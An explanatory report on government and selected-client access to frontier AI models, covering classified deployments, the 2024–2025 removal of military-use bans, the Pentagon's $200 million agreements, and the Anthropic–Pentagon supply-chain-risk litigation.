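# Government-only and selected-client access to frontier AI models

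## In what ways can a government or chosen client get more from an AI model than the public?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known come from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Anyone with a payment card can use most of these companies' models. Governments, armed forces and a small number of companies can sometimes get more: a model before its public release, looser rules on its use, a version that refuses fewer requests, or a copy on a secret network where the developer cannot monitor its use.

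Most of the public evidence about these arrangements dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from the United States. The most frequent customer in that evidence is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since an executive order of September 2025. The important questions for everyone else are whether such deals create capability that never reaches the open market and how much outsiders can find out about the deals.

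### How developers train, serve and restrict a model

To make a model, a developer runs a very large amount of text and other data through a program and adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until it predicts that data well. More training then teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and decline some requests. The result is in effect a very large file, and anyone who has it and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. The leading American companies mostly sell closed models, which means that the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests to a service and get answers back.

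Customers can't directly access a closed model's weights, so every request goes through the developer or a cloud company that hosts the model for the developer. The developer or host can choose, for each customer, which model to use, what checks to apply and how much computing to use for the reply. Most special treatment involves one of these choices.

Ordinary customers face several layers of restriction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes those on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, which leads it to refuse some requests. Separate software looks for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes step in, so a refusal may also come from a filter outside the model. Trained refusals,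 filters and monitoring together make up a model's safeguards. Customers are also bound by the usage policy, the developer's written rules on what they may do.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits, among other things, writing malware, designing weapons, building targeting software and tracking people without their consent. Customers who break it risk a warning, slower service or the loss of their account. But the policy itself cannot block a request, so the model answers a forbidden one if its training and the filters don't stop it.

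Some layers of restriction take more work than others to lift for one customer. A developer can loosen the rules with just a new contract, and can switch off a filter for one account without changing the model. A trained refusal is stored in the model's weights, so removing it usually takes fine-tuning, which is further training on new data to change a finished model's knowledge or behavior.

### Six ways to favor a client

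The simplest advantage is early access. Until a model's general release, a client that already has it can use capabilities that nobody else can buy. For example, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model while the public still could not. The public catches up if the developer later puts the same model on general sale, but the client keeps whatever it gained in the meantime. This matters a good deal in a field like hacking, where a flaw that one side finds first may be gone by the time the other side can look.

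Looser usage rules change only what a client is permitted to do with a model. Anthropic adopted this method early. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. A developer could extend the same permission to everyone by editing its policy, but it has little reason to do so for intelligence work, since private customers have no legal authority to do most of it.

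A government or chosen client can get a model that answers some requests the public model would refuse. Even harmless clients can need this. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Some members of the public can also get fewer refusals through trusted access programs, which give vetted customers a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the general public cannot use. Anthropic runs one such program for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, and Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work with Mythos, is similar. A less restricted model is less likely to be released to everyone, because the safeguards exist to stop the few people who would misuse the answers.

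Training a model differently changes what it can do. Anthropic says its Claude Gov models, built for US national security customers, better understand intelligence documents and languages that matter to national security. A contract or filter setting could not give a model these skills. Nothing technical prevents a developer from selling the same weights to everyone unless the training data was secret, because a model trained on classified files might repeat them.

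A client with more computing power can get more from the same model weights. It can have the model reason for longer on each problem, run many copies at once, and avoid the usage caps that other customers hit. The public can usually pay for the same benefits if the developer has spare capacity. In a shortage, clients with priority access have a real advantage, which is hard to see from outside because the model has the same name for everyone.

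The last way is to get a private copy of the model on the client's own network. The client can then use the model with secret data, and can keep using it even if the developer changes its mind, because the developer can no longer shut it off. The public can run private copies only of models whose developers publish the weights, which rules out closed models. Some foreign states also want stand-alone copies and negotiate for them in sovereign AI deals, which are agreements that give a state its own computing sites, model deployments or terms of access. Often a cloud company holds the weights of a private copy for the client, behind the same security barriers as the client's data.

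You can't tell from a product's name which of these advantages a client has received. A government version is any model or product offered only to public bodies, and it may differ from the public version only in where its servers are located. A model sold through a government channel can also be the same one the public gets. For example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers the public model Claude Fable 5.1 in its US government cloud (AWS, 2026), and Anthropic applies the same extra rules on data retention, safety review and access to that model wherever it is sold.

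A government client can also get less than the public, and may well do so even with a better model if the product built around it is worse. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and estimates that it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official was comparing it with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, which did not let the official build agents (programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps) or connect a model to an inbox. The time comparison is one anonymous person's estimate, but the missing features are concrete.

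The most important advantage would be a reserved capability, which is something a selected client can do with AI that no one can buy on the open market at that time. A head start on a stronger model creates a reserved capability for as long as the head start lasts. Looser rules alone do not create one if the public model would have given anyone the same answers.

### What it takes to put a model on a classified network

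A classified network is a government computer network that is approved for secret information and cut off from the internet. Public AI services cannot reach it, so someone has to install and run the model inside it.

The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level, which depends on how sensitive the data is and how much harm a breach would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four levels, the highest of which is for Secret data. Officials also refer to a Level 7, which Breaking Defense describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

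| Impact Level | Information | Who shares the service |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and unclassified data of low sensitivity | Any customer, over the internet |
| 4 | Unclassified data that law or policy requires agencies to protect | Mainly US public bodies and the contractors that support them |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including that of national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors working for them |
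| 6 | Classified data up to Secret | Federal users and their contractors, on separate infrastructure |
| 7 (semi-official) | The most highly classified data | Outside the DISA guide |

The difference between Levels 5 and 6 is easy to miss in news about "military AI". *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three products on GenAI.mil have cleared Level 5. The portal handles sensitive paperwork but not classified material.

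Approval takes two steps. DISA first decides whether a cloud service is secure enough for a given level. Some part of the Pentagon must sponsor the service, and an accredited outside assessor usually checks it against FedRAMP, the federal government's common standard for cloud security, and additional military controls. If DISA accepts the result, it grants a provisional authorization that covers only that service. The office that wants to use the service must then accept the risk to its own data and issue an authority to operate. At Level 6, the provider also needs security clearances for its buildings and staff. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting. Intelligence agencies have a separate standard, Intelligence Community Directive 503, and AWS's Secret cloud is approved under both systems.

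The cloud company supplies the isolated infrastructure. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* says this involves dedicated machines in a facility approved for classified work, a connection only to the military's secret-level network, and physical separation from every customer outside the federal government. US citizens with security clearances operate Microsoft's version. Despite this isolation, DISA expects the infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of what the provider sells commercially.

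The models in classified clouds have sometimes been ones the public can use too. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* announced that a publicly available Claude model was now in the company's Top Secret cloud. About a year later, the company's Secret cloud offered a government version, Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025).

Each new model then has to pass its own tests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the cloud providers and the Pentagon tested Anthropic's model without the company's supervision, giving it prompts that imitated real tasks and comparing its behavior with that of other models and of people. A deployed Claude model does not change, so Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it, and the testing begins again. Testing also delays unclassified use. Tucker (2026), in *The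 US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports months of security testing before the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work. Unless a client gets new models well before their release, a classified copy will tend to trail the public one.

### Why the developer may see nothing

A developer has a fair chance of noticing when a member of the public misuses a closed model, because the requests pass through systems it monitors. It can lose that visibility when the model runs on a classified network, which has no connection to the developer's offices. The cloud company may also keep requests from the developer. AWS, for example, promises that its model service does not retain customers' queries or share them with the companies that made the models.

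The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out what this meant for Claude Gov. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the tool could not block anything. Nor could Anthropic see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The usage policy for Pentagon work still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and no direct view of whether the Pentagon kept to them. (By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other developers' models, an official told Vincent.)

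A developer may still be able to see how its model is used in a classified deployment. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes one in which OpenAI keeps running its own safeguards, updates the classifiers that check for forbidden uses, and involves engineers and safety researchers with security clearances. If the arrangement works as described, some OpenAI staff can see a good deal. But the description comes from OpenAI's own post defending a disputed contract, and nobody without a clearance can check it. How much a developer sees depends on who runs the safeguards and what the contract allows, which can both differ between companies on the same network.

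### Four questions for every arrangement

Faced with any deal of this kind, a reader can ask what it reserves, from whom, for how long, and what outsiders can see.

A government or chosen client can get a model earlier than the public, permission to use it in more ways, answers it would refuse to give others, a more capable version, more computing power or a private copy. "Access to frontier AI" could mean any of these, or just a chatbot that the public has had for a year, so descriptions of a client's access should specify which kind it has.

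The excluded group may be the general public, a client's commercial rivals, foreigners, or other parts of the same government. OpenAI's agreement, for instance, excludes the Pentagon's own intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a separate contract.

A client's exclusive access to a model can be a head start that ends at general release, or it can be permanent. To measure a head start, an outsider needs the dates of the client's first use and the general release, and the date of first use is usually harder to find.

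How much the public can see limits how well anyone can answer the other three questions. Much of the detail about Claude Gov is public because Anthropic sued the government and a judge wrote down the facts. Announcements contain far less detail. In May 2026 the War Department named eight companies that would deploy AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks for "lawful operational use". It did not name the models or explain how they would differ from those sold to the public, and Breaking Defense noted that it gave no start date or price.

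## Why did AI developers drop their bans on military work in 2024 and 2025?

At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Google had public rules against military uses of their AI. By February 2025, all three had removed or relaxed those rules, and Anthropic had made exceptions to its own for intelligence work. That summer, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

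OpenAI and Google rewrote their rules for everyone. Anthropic and Meta kept their general rules but exempted selected governments from some of them, so those governments may use Claude or Meta's Llama models in ways that ordinary customers may not.

### Four rule changes in thirteen months

OpenAI was the first to drop its ban. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version told customers not to use the service to harm themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). It was part of a general rewrite that the company said would make the page clearer.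 Niko Felix, a spokesperson, said the policy still barred everyone, including the military, from using OpenAI's technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property, but would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

OpenAI's stated reason was a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build tools that secure open-source software. The company told Verdict it was unclear whether the old policy's use of the word "military" allowed such work. Critics thought the new wording allowed much more. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, pointed out that it emphasized flexibility and obeying the law, and that much weapons work is lawful. Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, who has studied AI since the 1970s, could imagine that the change let OpenAI support the infrastructure behind military operations, as long as the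 work did not directly involve developing weapons. She called it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it.

OpenAI's old ban may not have prevented much military use. In 2023 the company declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and custom chatbots on its platform suggested that military staff were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

Anthropic made a narrower change, also in 2024. It allowed selected agencies to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, which it said included combating human trafficking, detecting covert influence and sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military action, which might leave time for diplomacy. Its bans on designing or using weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious hacking still applied to those agencies. The exceptions covered only models that Anthropic rated level 2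 on its own risk scale.

Those limits described the first exceptions but did not restrict later ones. A clause in Anthropic's policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, lets the company tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas, which analyzes companies' terms for compliance staff, notes that the clause gives the public no way to learn which exceptions Anthropic has granted.

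Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under terms that prohibit military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses. In November 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US defense and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama despite those terms. Mobile World Live noted that the general prohibition remained in place. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* cites a Bloomberg report that Meta was giving similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

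Some uses went well beyond intelligence analysis. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) wrote that Oracle was using Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents, and that the contractor Scale AI was fine-tuning it to help national security teams plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg named no use that remained off limits to these clients and left it to governments to act ethically and within international law.

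Anyone can download Llama and run it, even for uses its license forbids. Days before Clegg's announcement, Reuters reported that researchers had used an older Llama model to develop applications for China's military. Meta's ban therefore mostly restrained people who respect licenses, such as American defense contractors.

Google had the best-known pledge, and staff had forced it out of the company. In 2018 Google was analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon under a program called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work that April and dozens resigned in May, as Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported. Google let the contract lapse and published a set of principles. In them Google listed four kinds of AI it would not pursue:

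- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

The same document said that Google would go on working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue.

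On February 4, 2025, Google deleted all four prohibitions on the list. The replacement, in Google's *Responsible AI*, has three broad aims: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. Google still promises to weigh benefits against risks and to stay consistent with international law and human rights, so two of the old prohibitions survive in a weaker form. The replacement has no equivalent of the bans on weapons and surveillance. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) report in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that a spokesperson declined to answer specific questions about either.

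Google staff objected again, but with less effect, and five months later the company had its Pentagon contract. HR Grapevine (2025) describes a company meeting for which employees submitted more than 190 questions. Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, told them that a lot had changed since 2018 and that it was good for society for Google to have a role in these discussions. VentureBeat reported that Tracy Pizzo Frey, who had spent five years putting the original principles into practice at Google Cloud, wrote that "the last bastion is gone". Human Rights Watch (2025) warned that military AI often relies on incomplete or faulty data, which endangers civilians, and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for battlefield decisions. It also expected a race to the bottom among developers.

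### Which explanations fit the timing?

Google's executives argued that AI had grown from a niche research subject in 2018 into a general-purpose technology as common as the mobile phone. This is a fair argument against OpenAI's old rule, which, read literally, would have stopped an army clerk from drafting an email with ChatGPT. But it doesn't explain why Google dropped its pledge on weapons, because the 2018 principles already allowed the military to use Google's technology for ordinary work.

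Military AI had not become clearly safer either. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, said most of the available systems were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. In the fall of 2024 the Marine Corps was still telling its staff to "distrust and verify" everything the models produced. A Pentagon task force studied generative AI for almost 18 months before approving it, with many precautions, in December 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all changed their rules by then.

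Rivalry with China is the reason the companies themselves stress most. Clegg wrote that China and other competitors were racing to build open models, and that American ones should become the world's standard, as Linux and Android had. Google wrote of a global competition in which democracies should lead. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, later put it more strongly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, describing the use of AI to defend democracies and defeat "our autocratic adversaries" as existentially important. These beliefs may well be sincere, but they also serve the companies' interests. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, saw Meta's announcement partly as a defense of its practice of publishing weights. The US government would presumably be reluctant to restrict models that its own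 forces depend on.

The record contains less evidence of government pressure. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an AFP story, noted that Google dropped its pledge weeks after its chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had loosened their restrictions under President Biden, whose Pentagon was eager to buy from AI developers and did not publicly threaten those that declined to work with it. Open coercion came in 2026, when the Pentagon punished Anthropic in a dispute over permitted uses of its models.

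The developers also faced pressure from competitors. By the time Google dropped its ban, three of its competitors had opened their models to national security work. A company that kept its ban would have lost the business and done little to prevent military use of AI, since the Pentagon could buy a similar model elsewhere.

The money was small at first. Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* calculated that the full $200 million would equal 2% of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, got xAI's Grok models for 42 cents per organization, according to GSA (2025). That price makes sense as a way into a much larger market, since Fortune (2026) puts total federal spending on technology at about $140 billion a year. OpenAI used its Pentagon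 award to launch a government business that also took in its existing work for NASA, the Treasury and the national laboratories.

The developers' hope of later sales and fear of losing them to competitors probably explain more than the other reasons, because they fit all four changes. This is an inference from dates and prices, and the only direct evidence of motive available to outsiders is the companies' public statements.

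### How much of the $200 million was committed

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded the four contracts. Each was an other transaction agreement, a US contract form often used for prototypes and exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists the value of OpenAI's agreement as $200,000,000, but the Pentagon obligated only $1,999,998 when it made the award.

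The larger number is a ceiling, the most the Pentagon could spend under the agreement. Obligated money is what it has legally committed. The Pentagon could decide later whether to commit any of the rest.

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) repeats both figures, to the dollar, for Anthropic, Google's public-sector company and AIQ Phase LLC. It does not name xAI, but the press release from CDAO (2025) that day lists xAI as the fourth winner, so xAI evidently signed through AIQ Phase. Together the four agreements had a ceiling of $800 million and initial commitments of $7,999,992, about 1% of the ceiling.

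Even the specialist press had trouble distinguishing a contract's headline value from the amount it guaranteed. In June, Breaking Defense contrasted OpenAI's award with big technology contracts that guarantee only a small part of their headline value, although OpenAI's guaranteed only 1% of its own. A month later, its *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* explained that spending would reach $800 million only if the Pentagon exercised every option on all four contracts.

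The public record for OpenAI's agreement had barely changed by the following spring. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page in a commercial database of government contracts, was last updated on March 31, 2026, and still shows about $2 million obligated. The Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and its potential value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999. Either the Pentagon had committed almost nothing more in nine months, or it was paying OpenAI through other agreements that this record doesn't include.

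OpenAI had at least one other military contract. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson found a $3.5 million deal to train the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch on OpenAI's platform. Almost nobody had written about the deal, though it was about 75% larger than the roughly $2 million committed under the better-known $200 million agreement.

Quoting the ceiling also exaggerates what a developer loses when a deal ends. In February 2026 Fortune reported the cancellation of Anthropic's "$200 million contract" and compared it with expected revenue of at least $18 billion that year. Even the full $200 million would be only about 1% of that revenue, and most of what Anthropic lost was the chance of further orders.

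### What the Pentagon asked for

The official notices describe all four projects in nearly the same words, as prototypes of frontier AI for national security problems in both "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means office work. CDAO said the companies would develop workflows for AI agents in various mission areas.

Each company emphasized something different. OpenAI (2025) wrote about health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defense, and did not mention warfighting. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the company's policies still prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. Anthropic said it would fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data and help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. Google offered its own AI chips, its Agentspace product and its data centers across the continental United States (Kelly, 2025, *Google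 Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*). xAI launched a line of products called Grok for Government on the day of its award, Axios reported in *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*.

Contract papers released under freedom-of-information law show that the Pentagon wanted advice as well as software. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, all four companies agreed to provide their best language models and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. They also agreed to brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and to send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises that simulate crises. In return, they could receive military test data and briefings on missions and threats. Under the contracts, the two sides would work together to refine the models for uses including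 intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

The companies also had to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models, so that the Pentagon would avoid "strategic surprise". Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called this a conflict of interest and said that independent assessors should do the work. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, saw a contradiction between the mention of autonomous systems and the firm limits on autonomous weapons that OpenAI and Anthropic later advertised. The contradiction is only partial, because not all autonomous systems are weapons.

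Most of what the Pentagon bought was already for sale to anyone. Breaking Defense described the awards as money for widely available commercial technology rather than custom military research. The prototypes fine-tuned on military data, which the public could not buy, were the most likely to provide capabilities reserved for the government. The Pentagon also received forecasts of future models, which help with planning but are not the same as early use. Later versions of the contracts added more deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions before releasing the contracts.

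## Who decides what the military may do with a commercial model?

The contracts of summer 2025 did not settle which military uses a developer could forbid. Talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon collapsed over this question in early 2026. In response, the Pentagon excluded Claude from its systems and tried to stop its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about those measures. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's talks collapsed. It accepted "all lawful purposes" wording and says it protected the same limits by other means.

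### How a contract negotiation became a blacklisting

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic had already loosened its rules a good deal, and by January 2026 its policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which later heard the dispute. The company agreed to remove most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

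Amodei gave his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also thought that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The objection about weapons could lapse as models improve. A promise to obey the law doesn't resolve the objection about surveillance, which is partly about gaps in the law itself.

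On January 9 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. From then on, a concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to a general policy.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

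Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The State Department, the Treasury and other agencies began cutting off Claude within days.

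Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about their ties to the company. The projected loss in total revenue is far larger than the $200 million its Pentagon agreement could have paid.

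### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth's determination rested on two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. CCIA is a technology trade group that joined a brief on Anthropic's side.

The California case concerned Section 3252, a 2010 procurement law. Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. Her central finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. She relied on Hegseth's accusation of "arrogance" and on a four-page memo containing the whole official rationale, in which Michael wrote that the risk grew when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic's restrictions had applied for two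 years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance and never recorded a concern about its supply chain.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not accept this, because Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute became public, and the punishment came one day after Amodei's statement.

She also found that the designation did not fit the law. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not openly stated contract terms. Hegseth also skipped required steps. He did not describe any milder measures he had considered. The rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Anthropic got no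 notice or chance to respond, which violated its right to due process.

The government's reasons also changed during the case. In March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach a deployed model, the government argued that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin took the change as a sign that the government's stated reasons were a pretext. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government did defeat the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

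The other case, brought under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in the supply of AI during an active war.

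On September 25 the same judges upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), traced the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions. The 2018 law covers actions that "manipulate" a system so as to "deny" its operation. According to CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. Neither meaning requires a bad motive, so the judges considered Anthropic's actions without weighing its reasons. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations.

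Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the same verbs as describing deception by "nefarious actors" and thought they could not cover a contractor that enforces its terms openly. She warned that the majority's reading makes any supplier a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. That seems to follow from the majority's definitions, and it applies well beyond AI, because commercial software licenses contain many restrictions.

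The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement between the courts. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the 2018 law does not require hostility. But the D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims, which Lin had upheld on largely the same facts. She examined the government's motives closely, while the appeals judges deferred more to the Pentagon on national security.

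Both rulings were in force in the fall of 2026. The Pentagon may keep Claude off its systems, and contractors may not use it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Contractors may still use Claude for other work, and civilian agencies may buy it.

Neither case is over. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). That case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In California, the government has appealed Lin's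 March injunction, but both sides asked for a pause until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Stanciuc reported that the government planned to appeal the August decision too (*US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, 2026).

### What OpenAI signed instead

Late on February 27, hours after Trump's order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put the company's models on the Pentagon's classified network. Extracts OpenAI published the next day allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The company also listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two are close to the exclusions Anthropic had insisted on.

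The contract wording is narrower than the red lines. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The wording on high-stakes decisions is limited in the same way. On surveillance, the original text restricted only the "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information".

Critics noticed the surveillance gap at once, and Altman went back to Michael to rework the text. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* pointed out that the first version would have left the Pentagon free to analyze location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from data brokers. The March 2 amendment prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with purchased data. The two sides had agreed on the text but not formally signed it when Axios reported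 the change. Altman admitted that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The amendment is an improvement, but it covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. It does not address one of Amodei's concerns, that a model might gather more information about Americans than anyone had asked for.

OpenAI relies at least as much on technical safeguards. It says it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the filters and other checks around the model, and that it will not supply models without safety training. The agreement covers only cloud deployment. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model running on the weapon itself. The argument is weaker for a weapon that stays in contact with a data center, since a model there could in principle choose its targets.

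OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

There is less public evidence about Google, xAI and later entrants. Hegseth's January order applies to all their contracts, and his remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that some accepted the clause without objecting. The May 2026 announcement of eight companies uses the phrase "lawful operational use", which matches the Pentagon's standard demand, but outsiders can't tell from it whether any of the eight negotiated exclusions or kept its own filters running.

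### Contract terms, legal references and technical limits

Anthropic wrote its two exclusions as plain contract terms, which would still bind the Pentagon if Congress legalized everything they forbid. But such terms are hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach, or of a disagreement over how much surveillance counts as "mass" surveillance. A supplier that does learn of a breach can sue or end the contract, but ending the contract does not switch off a model the supplier cannot reach. The customer can also refuse to sign the next contract unless the term is removed, as the Pentagon did.

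Much of OpenAI's contract wording refers to existing law. This is easier for a government to accept because it adds few restrictions beyond those already in law. But the limits may change when the law changes, and some of the rules are Pentagon policies, which the Pentagon can rewrite without Congress. OpenAI responds that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen it.

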